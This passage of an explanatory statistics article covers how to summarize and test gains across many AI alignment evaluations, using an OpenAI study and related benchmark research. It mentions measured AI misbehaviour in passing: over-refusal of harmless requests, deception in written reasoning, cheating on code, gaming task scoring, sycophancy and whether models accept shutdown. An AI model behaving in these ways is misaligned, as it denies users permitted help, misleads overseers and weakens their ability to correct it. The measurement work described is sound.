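Suppose a large evaluation shows a gain of 2 points with a standard error (SE) of 1, and a small one shows a gain of 20 points with an SE of 5. The ordinary mean is 11 points. The mean weighted by 1/SE² is 2.7 points, because the large evaluation gets 25 times the weight of the small one.

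These weights make sense if every evaluation measures the same true gain with different amounts of noise. That is hard to believe of a suite that covers both cheating on code and mental health advice. A deception evaluation with 100 items does not matter less than a trivia evaluation with 5,000 just because its score is noisier. The weights also favor evaluations on which the models are already near the top of the scale, where scores vary less. With equal numbers of pass-or-fail items, an evaluation with scores around 0.98 gets roughly 13 times the weight of one with scores around 0.50. (How much the true gains differ from one another is worth estimating in its own right, since it indicates what to expect from a new evaluation.)

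Researchers can instead weight evaluations by importance. Any particular set of weights is hard to justify, so Longjohn and colleagues plot which model wins under every possible weighting of their three task categories. A model that ranked sixth on the plain average came first when tasks with structured images had most of the weight. An unweighted average avoids this debate only by treating every evaluation as equally important, which may not be defensible.

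### Averaging headroom closed

Headroom closed is what physics teachers call the *normalized gain*. They use it to compare how much classes learned between tests at the start and end of a course. The physicist Richard Hake popularized it in 1998, partly because it seemed not to depend on how much students knew at the start. Nissen and colleagues tested this on 4,551 students in 89 courses and concluded that the measure is biased in favor of groups with high starting scores. Using Cohen's d instead led to different conclusions about which students had learned more.

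Noise in the starting score can also bias the average share of headroom closed. Suppose a baseline's true score is 0.90 and the treated model scores 0.95, so the true headroom closed is 50%. If the baseline is measured by chance at 0.94, the result is 17%, and if it is measured at 0.86, the result is 64%. The two errors are the same size, but the two results average only 40%. Navarrete-Ulloa, Giaconi and Contador (2026) prove in *Normal gains* that, under their model of learning, such noise lowers the average of individual ratios, while dividing the average gain by the average headroom avoids the bias in large samples. They advise computing both figures and treating a large discrepancy as a warning. Noise in the starting score makes high starters look worse, so it cannot explain the bias that Nissen and colleagues found.

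For the 13 evaluations in the table, the two figures are 16% and 12%. The average of the ratios is the higher one, so noise of this kind is not the main cause of the difference. The difference comes from the evaluation of emotional reliance, where the treated model went from 0.874 to a perfect score and so closed 100% of the headroom. Without that evaluation, the average of the ratios is 9%. An average of odds ratios would be infinite, because the odds for a perfect score are infinite.

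Headroom also depends on the highest score a model can realistically reach, which is below 1 on some evaluations because they contain faulty items. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which concerns tests of what information a model represents internally, recommends reporting the lowest and highest realistic scores, along with the raw score and the share of that range the model achieved. Other developers use a strong model's score as the upper end. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rescaling each score as (score − lower reference)/(upper reference − lower reference). Its developers raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared. The report warns that averages are directly comparable only if they use the same references.

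The main alternative to the arithmetic mean of headroom closed is the *geometric mean*, which is the nth root of the product of the values from n evaluations. A method that closes 50% of the headroom on each of two evaluations scores 50% under either mean. A method that closes 90% on one and 10% on the other also has an arithmetic mean of 50%, but its geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. Because the geometric mean favors balanced improvement, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose it as the target for AI agents that search for better training methods.

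Its weakness is that a single evaluation without improvement brings the whole result to zero. In the OpenAI team's 13 evaluations, the score for deception in the model's written reasoning went from 0.613 to 0.610. This 0.3-point decline could easily be noise, but it makes the result zero despite gains on the other 12 evaluations.

A common workaround is to replace zeros with a small positive number. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which combines measures of how efficiently organizations use AI, sets the minimum at one billionth. But the choice of minimum can determine the result. For the 13 evaluations, a minimum of one billionth gives a geometric mean of about 2%, while 0.01 gives about 8%. Researchers who want to reward balanced results could avoid this problem by reporting the arithmetic mean with the worst single result.

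### Evaluations that point in opposite directions

All of these summaries require that a higher score be better on every evaluation. Reversing some scales usually achieves this, but even then, behavior that raises the score on one evaluation can lower the score on another.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark, and examined how these abilities were related. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three abilities, which the researchers interpret as strictness in refusing, truthfulness and handling of harm in context, explained 77%.

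OR-Bench-Hard conflicts most sharply with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Models score well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Across models, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.89, but both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard scores, at between −0.67 and −0.77. This is because models that readily refuse harmful requests also readily refuse harmless ones that look harmful.

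Averaging the three scores as they stood canceled out much of the shared signal. The mean correlation between pairs of benchmarks was −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score on all three meant a stricter model, raised it to 0.78. When models were ranked using only 25 well-chosen items, the correlation with their ranking on the full composite was 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it. For an average of all eight benchmarks, estimated from 25 random items, the same reversal raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82.

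The reversal makes the average more coherent, but as a measure of strictness rather than safety. A model that refused every request would get the top score. Despite the cancellation, the original average penalizes such a model on one of the three benchmarks, but too little, because refusing raises its scores on the other two. Suppose training makes a model more inclined to refuse everything, and it gains 10 points on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but loses 15 on OR-Bench-Hard. The mean gain is +1.7 points, with two wins out of three, although the model has become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

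## Testing many evaluations at once

Besides summarizing a whole suite with averages and win counts, researchers usually test each gain separately to see which are more than noise. With dozens of tests, some results will look significant by luck. If the new training had changed nothing, each of the 53 tests in the OpenAI study would have had a 5% chance of producing a p-value of 0.05 or less. The expected number of false positives would be 53 × 0.05 = 2.65, about half of them apparent improvements and half apparent regressions. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵³, or 93%.

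### The family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate

One remedy is to limit the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The *Bonferroni correction* does this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so with 53 evaluations a result needs a p-value of at most 0.05/53, about 0.0009, to count as significant. The chances of a false positive on each test then add up to at most 5%, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent.

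*Holm's procedure* gives the same protection but can find more significant results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/53, the second with 0.05/52 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The results before that one are significant.

With thresholds this strict, researchers miss many real improvements. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers often don't need to rule out every error. If doctors compare a new treatment with the standard one on many outcomes, the conclusion that the new treatment is better can survive a few false positives. They need to control the family-wise error rate when they pick a single winner from several new treatments, because one false positive may be enough to make the choice wrong. A claim that training improved a model across dozens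 of evaluations is more like the first case.

For such cases, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The share counts as zero when nothing is significant. When no evaluation has truly changed, every significant result is a false positive, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some have changed, the false discovery rate is usually the more lenient standard.

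### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Researchers choose the false discovery rate q that they will tolerate, often 5%, and then take four steps:

1. Sort the n p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th smallest p-value the threshold (i/n) × q.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare that result significant, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

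Suppose five evaluations have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.40:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Significant results** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

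All three methods apply the same threshold to the smallest p-value, but the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds then rise fastest. The review *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* notes that methods controlling the false discovery rate generally produce much longer lists of discoveries than methods controlling the family-wise rate. Benjamini–Hochberg also starts from the largest p-value and works down, so a result that misses its own threshold is still significant if a larger p-value meets the threshold for its rank.

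Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. One part of the trial compared the treatments on 15 outcomes, and nine of the p-values were below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction leaves three significant results, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure leaves four. The fourth is the reduction in deaths, whose p-value of 0.0095 is below its threshold of (4/15) × 0.05 = 0.013.

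Some papers report *q-values*, which already include the correction. A result's q-value is the lowest false discovery rate at which it would still be significant. In the example with five evaluations, the p-value of 0.012 becomes a q-value of 0.02.

### What the correction guarantees for the 33 significant results

Jagadeesh and colleagues do not state the false discovery rate they chose for the 53 evaluations. If it was the usual 5% and they corrected all 53 two-sided tests together, then on average, over many repeated measurements, no more than 5% of the significant results would be false positives. Five percent of the 33 significant results is 1.65, so a reader can expect one or two false positives at most, although this list could contain more.

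The true rate may well be lower. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) explains that for independent tests, the false discovery rate equals the chosen level multiplied by the share of tests in which nothing really changed. If nothing had really changed on 20 of the 53 evaluations, the rate would be 5% × 20/53, or about 1.9%.

This rate applies to the whole list, and it can be much higher in parts of the list. With 33 significant results out of 53, the procedure accepts any p-value up to (33/53) × 0.05, or about 0.031. If 20 evaluations had no true change, roughly 20 × 0.031 = 0.6 of them would pass by luck on average, half in each direction. About 0.3 of the 30 improvements would then be false positives, or 1%, compared with 0.3 of the 3 regressions, or 10%. The regressions are therefore less certain than the improvements, though most of the regressions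 are probably real.

The correction also doesn't give the probability that any particular result is false. A result with a p-value of 0.03 is much weaker than one with a p-value of 0.00001, even if both are on the list of significant results. Whether the weaker one is on the list depends on the other evaluations. Suppose a team runs ten evaluations, one with a p-value of 0.03 and the rest with p-values above 0.05. None of the results is significant after the correction. If the team adds 30 evaluations on which the model improved overwhelmingly, the threshold for the 0.03 result rises to (31/40) × 0.05 = 0.039, and it becomes significant even though the evidence for it hasn't changed.

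The *local false discovery rate* is the estimated probability that a single finding is false, given the strength of its evidence. Calculating it requires a model of how the p-values of true and false findings are distributed. In a comment on research into large numbers of genes, Benjamini (2008) argued for using the ordinary false discovery rate when reporting an experiment. He accepted that the local rate could help a scientist decide what to do next.

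### When the tests are correlated

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, and later work extended it to some kinds of positive dependence. For one-sided tests with normally distributed errors, the guarantee holds if none of the correlations are negative. Two-sided tests are harder to analyze because an extreme result in either direction counts.

For about twenty years, many statisticians believed that the procedure was also safe for correlated two-sided tests with normal errors. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with an example where the chosen rate is 1% but the actual rate exceeds 1.04%. The AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof after about 90 minutes of reasoning. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, then showed that when the chosen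 rate is 5%, the actual rate in the worst case is at least 6.3%. These examples use large numbers of tests with carefully arranged correlations, and an increase from 5% to 6.3% would hardly change the interpretation of the OpenAI results.

If the tests can depend on one another in any way, the guarantee weakens by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, where n is the number of tests. For 53 tests the factor is about 4.6, so a chosen rate of 5% guarantees only a rate of 23% or less. Researchers can restore the 5% guarantee by running the procedure at 1.1%, but they will then miss more real changes.

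Correlation also makes false positives occur together. If 53 evaluations had no true change and their errors were all identical, 95% of studies would have no false positives and the other 5% would have 53. The false discovery rate would still be 5%, but that wouldn't help someone reading one of the studies with 53 false positives. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) warn about this problem in biological data in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*.

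Dependence between tests matters little for the claim about the two models, because measurement noise is nearly independent across evaluations. The claim about the training method has a more basic problem. P-values calculated for two fixed models don't account for random variation between training runs, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this.

### On at least how many evaluations did the model improve?

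A claim of broad improvement is mainly about how many evaluations truly improved. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't quite answer this, because it limits the average share of errors and does not give a number that researchers can state with 95% confidence. A *partial conjunction test* does. For a chosen number u, it tests the hypothesis that fewer than u of the n evaluations truly improved. The Bonferroni form uses the u-th smallest p-value:

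p-value for "at least u improved" = (n − u + 1) × (u-th smallest p-value)

Researchers start at u = 1 and increase it until the result exceeds 0.05. The last value that passed is a lower bound on the number of true improvements, with 95% confidence. For the five p-values in the table:

- **At least 1:** 5 × 0.001 = 0.005
- **At least 2:** 4 × 0.004 = 0.016
- **At least 3:** 3 × 0.012 = 0.036
- **At least 4:** 2 × 0.03 = 0.06

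The results support at least three true improvements, one fewer than the four discoveries under Benjamini–Hochberg.

To see why the formula works, suppose that only two of the five evaluations truly improved. For three p-values to be 0.012 or less, at least one of the other three evaluations must have reached that level by luck. The chance of this is at most 3 × 0.012, or 3.6%, which is low enough to reject the idea that only two improved. If three truly improved, the chance that one of the other two reached 0.03 by luck is up to 6%, which is too high to reject the idea that only three improved. These limits hold no matter how the evaluations are related. The formula's count always matches the number of significant results under Holm's procedure, so researchers can also name the evaluations counted.

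The method came to language processing from work on replication in other sciences. *Selective inference in complex research* (Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli, 2009) used a study of genetic risks for type 2 diabetes as its example. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to published comparisons of language processing systems, as a replacement for the common practice of counting the datasets with p-values below 0.05. In simulations of 100 independent datasets with no true difference, that count overstated the number of improvements 96% of the time, while the Bonferroni form of the method did so 0.1% of the time.

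Their clearest real example compares two systems that judge whether a product review is positive or negative. Each system was trained on reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and tested on another, such as kitchen appliances, which gave 12 combinations. The newer system was significantly better on 10 of them by the simple count, and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the published p-values also gives 10. The partial conjunction test supports at least 6, because the sixth smallest p-value gives 7 × 0.0038 = 0.027 and the seventh gives 6 × 0.0119 = 0.071. The other four improvements may still be real, but the evidence is not strong enough to establish them at this standard.

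For independent datasets, Dror and colleagues recommend a version based on *Fisher's method*, which combines all the p-values from the u-th smallest upward, so it can draw on many weak results. When they compared two programs that analyze sentence structure on seven kinds of text, only two differences were significant. The other five p-values were all between 0.08 and 0.17, which would be unlikely by chance alone, and Fisher's method supported at least five true improvements. But Fisher's method is unsafe for correlated datasets. In a simulation with no true differences and some correlation, it overstated the number of improvements 23% of the time, compared with 5% for the Bonferroni form.

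A partial conjunction test for improvements needs one-sided p-values, which are small only when the new method does better. Dror and colleagues conclude that one part-of-speech tagger is better than another in six languages, but their accuracy figures show the other tagger ahead in three of them. This is probably because their p-values were two-sided, so a difference in either direction could make them small.

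The OpenAI study's published totals are not enough to determine how many true improvements can be claimed. Claiming at least 30 would require the 30th smallest one-sided p-value to be at most 0.05/24, or about 0.002. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% would count one-sided p-values up to about 0.016 as significant. With a table of all 53 p-values, readers could calculate how many improvements the results support.

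### Why "no significant regression" is weak evidence

Corrections for multiple testing protect against reporting changes that did not happen, but they also make real regressions harder to detect. A decline with a p-value of 0.04 would be significant if tested alone but might not be after correction. A small evaluation could miss a serious decline even without correction.

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models on instruction following. The baseline scored 0.164 and the treated model 0.176, a gain of 1.2 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to +5.9. The data show no significant regression, but they are compatible with a true decline of up to 3.5 points, about a fifth of the baseline's score. The paper's heading for this part, "No evidence of capability degradation", is accurate, but the interval does not establish its claim elsewhere that the training "does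 not impair instruction following".

To support that stronger statement, researchers can use a *non-inferiority test*. Before seeing the results, they fix a margin, the largest decline they would consider acceptable. They then test the hypothesis that the true decline is at least that large. If the lower end of the confidence interval is above the negative of the margin, they can reject the hypothesis and call the new model non-inferior. The lower end for instruction following is −3.5, so the result passes with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 2.

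Researchers have to set the margin before they see the interval, because afterward they could choose a margin that passes, such as 4 points here. A strict margin also requires a lot of data. The standard error of the instruction-following gain is about 2.4 points. If the two models were equally good, the standard error would have to be about 0.7 points for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, which would take about 11 times as much data.

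Benjamini and Hochberg noted the same distinction in the heart attack trial. The researchers had also compared the two groups of patients on 11 characteristics before treatment, and the problem there was to show that the groups were equivalent.

Showing that nothing in a large suite got worse is harder still, because each evaluation has to pass its own non-inferiority test. The tests need no correction for multiple testing, since the claim requires all of them to pass, but the chance of that can be tiny. If a model is truly no worse on any of 53 evaluations and each independent test has a 90% chance of confirming it, all 53 will pass only 0.4% of the time. A partial conjunction test can support a more modest claim, such as non-inferiority on at least 45 evaluations.

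Nonsignificant results call for similar caution. The OpenAI team trained a control model on the same conversations but rewarded it for generic helpfulness. On ten representative evaluations, the control showed no significant improvement, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Two models with nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, so the best test of the reward's effect is to compare the models directly. Here, the control's q-values were all 0.75 or higher, about what noise would produce, so the contrast is unlikely to be the result of the control narrowly missing the threshold.

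### Tests that never appear in the table

A correction can account only for the comparisons that researchers include in it. They may have made many others while deciding what to report.

Developers usually save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. If they evaluate ten checkpoints and report the best, they select partly for luck. When the ten scores have equal true values and independent errors, the best will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.5, the bias is about 1.1 standard errors. Jagadeesh and colleagues report scores at the final training step for the models trained only on health or without health, which avoids this selection as long as they fixed the number of steps in advance.

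Dropping evaluations can have a similar effect. Suppose a team runs 60 evaluations on which nothing has changed and drops the ten with the worst results. About 30 of the remaining 50 will be wins, and the mean gain will be about 0.3 of a single evaluation's standard error instead of zero. A team may have innocent reasons for leaving evaluations out. One of the counts in the OpenAI paper covers ten "retained" health and mental health evaluations for which both models had results at step 200. Missing results cause no bias if the reason is technical, but readers need to know how many evaluations were left out and why.

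Selecting among methods can cause the largest bias, because a search may cover so many of them. Suppose researchers try 150 training methods that are all exactly as good as the baseline. Each measured gain is then pure noise. If the noise is normally distributed and independent, the largest of n gains will on average exceed zero by this much:

| Methods tried | Average gain of the best, in standard errors |
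|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 150 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

With a standard error of 2 points, the best of 150 worthless methods would appear to improve the score by 5.3 points. That gain is 2.65 standard errors, which has a two-sided p-value of about 0.008, so it would look like solid evidence to a reader who did not know about the other 149 methods. The Bonferroni correction for 150 tests would require a p-value of about 0.0003. AI agents are making such large searches easier by doing the work, as they did in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner.

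Averaging over many evaluations reduces only the part of the bias that comes from measurement error. If each of 53 evaluations has an independent standard error of 3.2 points, their mean has a standard error of 0.44 points, and the best of 150 methods gains about 1.2 points by luck. If randomness in training also typically shifts each model's mean score by 2 points, the bias rises to about 5.4 points.

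Gains selected for being significant are inflated too. Suppose every evaluation has a true gain of 5 points and a standard error of 3.2. Only measured gains above 6.3 points will be significant, and those will average 8.4 points. The OpenAI team's mean of 9.1 points avoids this bias because it includes all 53 evaluations.

The usual way to correct for picking the best-scoring method is to test it again on data that played no part in the choice. New test items remove the advantage the method got from lucky measurements, but if the researchers test the same trained model, any luck in its training run remains. To remove that too, they have to retrain the model with a new seed.

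## Correlated evaluations and how many independent tests they amount to

The sign test's probability of about 6 in 10 million for 44 or more wins is correct only if the evaluations are independent, like separate coin tosses. If their results tend to rise and fall together, 53 of them carry less information than 53 independent results would. How much less depends on a correlation, and people often confuse three different ones.

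### Scores, gains and errors

Two evaluations' *scores* may be correlated across models. For example, if someone tests 20 models for honesty and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and the more honest models are also less sycophantic, the two evaluations rank the models similarly. This correlation matters when deciding whether one evaluation can replace the other for choosing among models. It is also the easiest kind to measure, because many models have published scores.

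The *gains* may be correlated across repetitions of the training. Suppose a team repeats the whole experiment many times, with new training seeds for the treated model and the baseline. If repetitions with an unusually large honesty gain also tend to have an unusually large sycophancy gain, a single lucky run can produce many wins. This correlation matters for the claim that the method works. Claiming that it works on evaluations nobody has run also depends on how similar the gains are within a family of evaluations. If the training happens to suit one family, five evaluations from it may provide little more evidence than one.

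Finally, the *measurement errors* may be correlated even when both models are fixed. Evaluations that share items also share the sampling error from those items. A shared grader can be a bigger problem. If a language model that grades responses scores cautious wording too highly, and the new training makes a model more cautious, then the measured gain will be too large on every evaluation that uses that grader, however many items each one has. Correlation between measurement errors is the kind that matters for the claim that one particular model beats another.

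A high correlation between scores on two evaluations doesn't imply a high correlation between gains on them. For example, larger models may do better on both honesty and sycophancy evaluations, which makes the scores correlated across models, even though a particular training method's gains on the two are unrelated.

### The effective number of evaluations

Suppose that n gains each have variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so:

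variance of the mean = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²)/n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent gains, the variance would be just σ²/n. The *effective number of evaluations* is the number of independent evaluations whose mean would be as precise as the mean of the correlated ones:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If some pairs are more correlated than others, the formula still holds with the average correlation, provided that the gains have equal variances.

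Jagadeesh and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.107 between evaluation scores. If the gains on their 53 evaluations had the same correlation, the effective number of independent evaluations would be 53/(1 + 52 × 0.107), or about 8. The sign test uses only the direction of each gain, so it depends on the correlation between the gains' signs. For normally distributed gains centered on zero with correlation ρ, that is (2/π) × arcsin(ρ), or 0.068 here. The standard deviation of the number of wins then rises from 3.6 to 7.8. The 44 wins are 2.3 standard deviations above average instead of 4.8, and the probability of doing at least that well by luck rises to about 1%.

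| Average correlation between gains | Effective number for 53 evaluations | Limit with unlimited evaluations | Standard deviations above average for 44 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | none | 4.8 |
| 0.02 | 26 | 50 | 3.7 |
| 0.107 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.1 |

Small correlations have a large effect because 53 evaluations form 1,378 pairs. They also limit the benefit of adding evaluations, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.107, going from 53 evaluations to 1,000 would raise the effective number only from 8.1 to 9.3.

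The figure of 0.107 is only a stand-in for the correlation between gains, because it was calculated from the scores of 13 models on 33 evaluations. The true correlation between gains could be lower, because the 13 models differ in size and generation, which can move many scores together, while the treated model and its baseline had the same starting point and the same amount of computation. It could also be higher, because the training targets tendencies that many evaluations may share, so a run in which it works unusually well could raise many scores at once. The 2.3 is therefore not a corrected result for the study. For the claim about the two trained models, where measurement errors are nearly independent, 4.8 remains about right.

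### The OpenAI team's correlation analysis

Jagadeesh and colleagues measured these correlations to find out whether different alignment evaluations reflect common tendencies. Their 13 models all came from OpenAI and ranged from o3 to GPT-5.5, including small models and versions specialized for coding. For each pair of evaluations, they computed the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two rank the models.

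With so few models, the correlation between any two evaluations is unreliable, since even unrelated evaluations would have a correlation beyond ±0.5 about 8% of the time. The average over all 528 pairs is more stable, and the team used a *permutation test* to find how much it could vary by chance. They shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real relationship between evaluations, and recalculated the average each time.

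They also ran a *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of evaluations that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured 28.2% of that variation. This figure also needs to be compared with the result for random scores, because 13 models can differ in at most 12 independent directions, so even random scores produce a sizable first component.

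In a third analysis, the team left out one evaluation at a time, computed the first component from the rest, and checked how well it predicted the models' ranking on the missing one. They then repeated all three analyses after removing the part of each score that they could predict from the models' results on science, mathematics and coding tests.

| | Result | Middle 95% of shuffled results | Result after adjusting for capability |
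|---|---|---|---|
| **Average correlation** | 0.107 | −0.019 to 0.029 | 0.063 |
| **Variation on first component** | 28.2% | 15.3% to 20.8% | 28.8% |
| **Correlation with left-out evaluation** | 0.288 | −0.098 to 0.097 | 0.165 |

All the results fall outside the ranges for shuffled data, which are almost the same after adjusting for capability. The evaluations seem to have something in common across these models, but it is weak. A correlation of 0.288 means that the first component accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rankings on a typical left-out evaluation. The shuffling also treats the 13 models as unrelated, although several are closely related, so the ranges are probably too narrow.

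The evaluations also share the common tendency unevenly. If all 33 contributed equally to the first component, their average correlation would be about 0.26, so some must contribute little or correlate negatively with it. Some evaluations of the same behavior agreed closely, including two of sycophancy, but two tests of whether a model games the scoring of its tasks did not. The team's own trait evaluation had an average correlation of 0.25 with the others. It correlated most strongly with an internal test of factual accuracy (0.85) and with DeceptionBench, a public benchmark of deceptive behavior (0.84).

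Jagadeesh and colleagues limit their conclusion to this set of models.

### A trade-off that vanished with more models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) shows why that limit matters. It audits safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions. Two of the benchmarks are R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if recorded agent sessions were unsafe, and AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Across 18 models, how well a model recognized harmless sessions had almost no correlation with how well it did on AgentHarm (+0.02). Among the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety.

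The early result was not unusual. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with the full set, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out. Errors from the choice of test items were too small to explain the disagreement between the benchmarks.

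They then looked for a common factor in three agent-safety scores and two knowledge tests. *Horn's parallel analysis*, a standard test, keeps a component only if it captures more variation than the corresponding component in random data of the same size. It kept none when applied to the models' rankings, whereas the first component in the OpenAI analysis passes a similar comparison. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks test quite different things and, as Wang and colleagues point out, 18 models and five scores are too few to rule out a common factor. Still, the audit doesn't support a general safety factor, and it is a reason to be cautious about patterns in a panel of 13 models.

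Petrova and Burden (2026) provide the strongest evidence for a common factor, in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as admitting uncertainty and accepting shutdown. The average correlation between behaviors was 0.54, and one component captured 60.2% of the variation. Horn's test kept only that component. With the same average correlation, 53 evaluations would amount to fewer than two independent ones.

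That figure may be too high for suites like OpenAI's. All 37 behaviors come from one benchmark, which uses one scoring scale and one main grader, the language model Claude Opus 4.5. The grader's scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on 50 scenarios, but Petrova and Burden acknowledge that language models may have systematic blind spots. Any resulting error would affect the scores for many behaviors at once and could look like a common factor. OpenAI's 53 evaluations came from many developers and used different grading procedures, so such errors are less likely to affect all of them.

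Researchers can check for shared grader errors by changing the grader. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of harmful compliance under jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). Both tests used OpenAI graders. When they replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate graded by Google's Gemini, the correlation fell only to 0.67, so the common grader family probably explains little of the correlation.

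Other work suggests that safety benchmarks measure several factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three abilities account for results on eight safety benchmarks better than one does, and they estimate a correlation of 0.01 between strictness in refusing and truthfulness. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds that benchmarks with the same label consistently rank models alike when they test capabilities, but not when they test safety. This doesn't necessarily mean that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like safety may have several dimensions.

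### Redundancy in capability suites

Several 2026 studies estimate how much the benchmarks in a suite overlap, mostly for capability benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) estimates that the six benchmark scores on a public leaderboard of 4,576 models behave like about 1.7 independent dimensions. Two of the benchmarks, one of reasoning and one of knowledge, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing the knowledge benchmark changed the estimated number of dimensions by less than 0.02.

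Their measure, the *participation ratio*, counts the independent directions in which models differ, which is different from the effective number of evaluations. For standardized scores, the participation ratio is n/(1 + (n − 1)r²), where r² is the average squared correlation. With a correlation of 0.107 between every pair, 53 evaluations have a participation ratio of about 33 but an effective number of 8. A suite with weak correlations can still have plenty of variety, but the correlations add up when researchers average the scores or count wins.

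A suite's list of topics is a poor guide to its variety. Sha and Zhao found that 14 subjects in one knowledge benchmark amounted to 1.1 dimensions. They also found that 100 programming tasks using a single software library had almost as many dimensions as 100 tasks spread over seven libraries. The correlation between benchmarks also depends on which models are included. Scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark correlated at −0.64 among 188 well-known models and at about +0.5 among all 4,576.

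Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with two sets of agent software. They picked benchmarks one at a time, always adding the one least correlated with those already chosen. After 12 picks, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those chosen. The 12 are not independent, since the last one added had a correlation of 0.69 with an earlier pick. StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, was the only safety benchmark among the 12.

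*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.487 between 12 robotics and spatial reasoning benchmarks across 51 models. Adjusting for general capability reduced the correlation to 0.250. Merging two pairs of near-duplicate benchmarks moved 22 of the 51 models by at least three places in the rankings.

| Tests | Models | Variation on one factor |
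|---|---|---|
| 33 alignment evaluations (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | 13 | 28% |
| 3 agent-safety scores and 2 knowledge tests (Wang and colleagues) | 18 | 41% |
| 8 safety benchmarks (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues) | 134 | 47% |
| 12 robotics and spatial benchmarks (Navasardyan and Davtyan) | 51 | 55% |
| 37 alignment behaviors in one benchmark (Petrova and Burden) | 24 | 60% |
| 54 mostly capability benchmarks (Shi and colleagues) | 8, each with 2 sets of agent software | 67% |
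| 6 capability benchmarks (Sha and Zhao) | 4,576 | 76% |

These shares are only roughly comparable, partly because one factor explains more of the variation in a small suite by chance. Still, capability suites tend to have a stronger common factor than alignment suites. A more capable model usually does better on mathematics, coding and science, while alignment evaluations can reward opposite behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look similar. An alignment suite is therefore not necessarily as repetitive as a capability leaderboard. These figures also do not show how strongly the gains from one training method are correlated across evaluations.

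### What a common factor explains and what it costs

Jagadeesh and colleagues need some explanation for why rewarding good conduct in conversations should reduce cheating on code. A common factor would provide one:

1. Many alignment evaluations depend partly on the same underlying tendency, such as honesty.
2. Training on beneficial traits strengthens that tendency.
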